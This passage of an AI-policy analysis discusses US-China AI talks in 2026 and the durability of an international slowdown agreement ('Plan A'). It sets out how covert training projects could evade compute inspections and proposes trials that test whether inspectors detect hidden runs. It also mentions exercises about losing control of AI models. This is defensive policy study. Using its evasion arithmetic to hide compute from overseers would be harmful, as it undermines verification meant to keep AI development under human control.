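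Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed. Three days later, Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said the two countries could work on safeguards together, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins". By late November, neither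 president had announced any agreement to slow AI progress, though they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In the table's terms, Trump was describing a very large gain from being the only one to race, and he assumed that the winner stays in control. As long as leaders believe this, stronger AI will make an agreement harder to keep. The incidents of 2026 do not seem to have changed Trump's mind, though they came early and did limited damage.

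So far, the two governments have agreed only to measures that don't slow AI development. A later pause would need an incident channel and shared testing methods, so the dialogue may be useful preparation, but it is weak evidence of whether either country would accept a limit that required it to give something up. The relationship could also deteriorate before that question arises. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain it.

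### How long an agreement would have to last

An early agreement has to last until the most dangerous stage of takeoff. One Plan A author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Another estimates a roughly 20 percent chance that a covert project overtakes the participants or comes close enough to force them to race. If these risks were independent, an agreement would have about a 40 percent chance of avoiding both. Both estimates are personal judgements, since no comparable agreement exists.

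The second author thinks a covert project would do slightly more harm than a breakdown, but is so much less likely that breakdown is the larger risk overall. The author also uses the 50 percent estimate to argue for Plan A over a complete shutdown, because a shutdown that has to last for decades while people look for a solution would be exposed to the same danger for longer.

If the risk of breakdown is the same every year, a 50 percent chance over ten years means about 6.7 percent a year. An agreement signed five years before the most dangerous stage would then have about a 71 percent chance of still working when that stage arrived. A government that cared only about having an agreement at that stage would do better to wait if it thought a late deal was more than 71 percent as likely to be reached as an early one. If the chance of reaching an early deal were 20 percent, a late deal with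 about a 14 percent chance would be just as good.

This calculation leaves out the research that people could do in the extra five years, and including it would favour signing early. It also assumes that an agreement stays equally stable over time. Habit and working inspections could strengthen the agreement, but a growing stockpile of chips would weaken it, because a country that broke the agreement could develop AI much faster.

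### Finding hidden computing power

A covert project needs the same amount of computing power however much the rest of the world has. As the world's total grows, that amount becomes a smaller share of it, so inspectors have to account for a larger share of the total to rule the project out. Suppose a covert project becomes dangerous once it has the equivalent of 100,000 of today's best chips, and the world has 20 million. Inspectors can then rule it out with up to 0.5 percent of the total unaccounted for. If the total grows a hundredfold, as Plan A allows between 2030 and 2033, that limit falls to 0.005 percent.

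More efficient algorithms shrink the share further because the project needs fewer chips. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds a year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the project would need only about 3,700 chips after three years. If the total number of chips also grew a hundredfold, inspectors could miss no more than about two in a million.

One of Plan A's authors gives a median estimate that a competent covert project in China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If that share stayed constant, the diverted compute would equal half of the world's 2030 total by 2033 and fifty times that total by 2040. A halt on new chips would prevent this growth but would not solve the problem, because algorithms could keep improving. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, 0.5 percent of a fixed stock could do slightly more after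 five years than the whole stock could at the start.

Openness makes it easier to judge whether the permitted work is safe, but it also helps covert projects. Another of the plan's authors estimates that if companies published all their training code and algorithms, covert projects could use about 38 percent of total capabilities progress. Governments and the public would get 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions. If selected auditors saw the research and released only filtered reports, covert projects could use 24 percent of that progress, and outsiders would get 40 percent of the safety information. Under near-total secrecy, covert projects could use 7 percent, but outsiders would get almost no safety information.

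Because compute and efficiency keep growing, even people who want to pause late have a strong practical reason to start verification early. Governments could record new chips as factories made them, while the total was still fairly small. If they waited until takeoff, inspectors would have to trace a much larger stock that companies had already bought, resold or smuggled. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models, since those models could do AI research. IFP wants a consortium led by CAISI and industry to develop verification technology, and wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement, neither of which commits anyone to a pause.

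### Testing a late agreement in advance

Governments could run a trial to test how well inspectors detect hidden training runs. IFP proposes building a data centre whose operations inspectors can fully verify. One team could try to hide a training run there while American and Chinese inspectors looked for it. The organisers would record how many hidden runs the inspectors found and how many days it took to find each one, then repeat the trial with smaller runs and more efficient algorithms. If inspectors usually needed months, a late agreement could not rely on catching violations in time. The trial would not show whether inspectors could find an undeclared data centre, so intelligence agencies would have to test that separately.

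If each government promptly used the incident channel to report incidents that embarrassed it, the other would have more reason to believe its reports during a pause. The two countries could then try a joint pause of two weeks under inspection, which is no longer than OpenAI's pause in August. If they could not keep to that, they would be unlikely to keep to a year-long pause. Keeping to it would be only modest evidence that they would keep to a late agreement, because neither would have had much to gain by cheating on such a short pause.

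The hardest thing to learn is what leaders would do once they thought they could win. Senior officials from both countries could take part in private exercises, set late in takeoff, in which evaluators gave them increasingly strong evidence that they would lose control of the next model. If most officials chose to race even when evaluators put the chance of losing control above half, governments should not count on a late agreement. But people may behave differently in an exercise, so how each government reacts to the next serious incident will be better evidence, especially whether it treats the incident as a shared danger or as a reason to get ahead.
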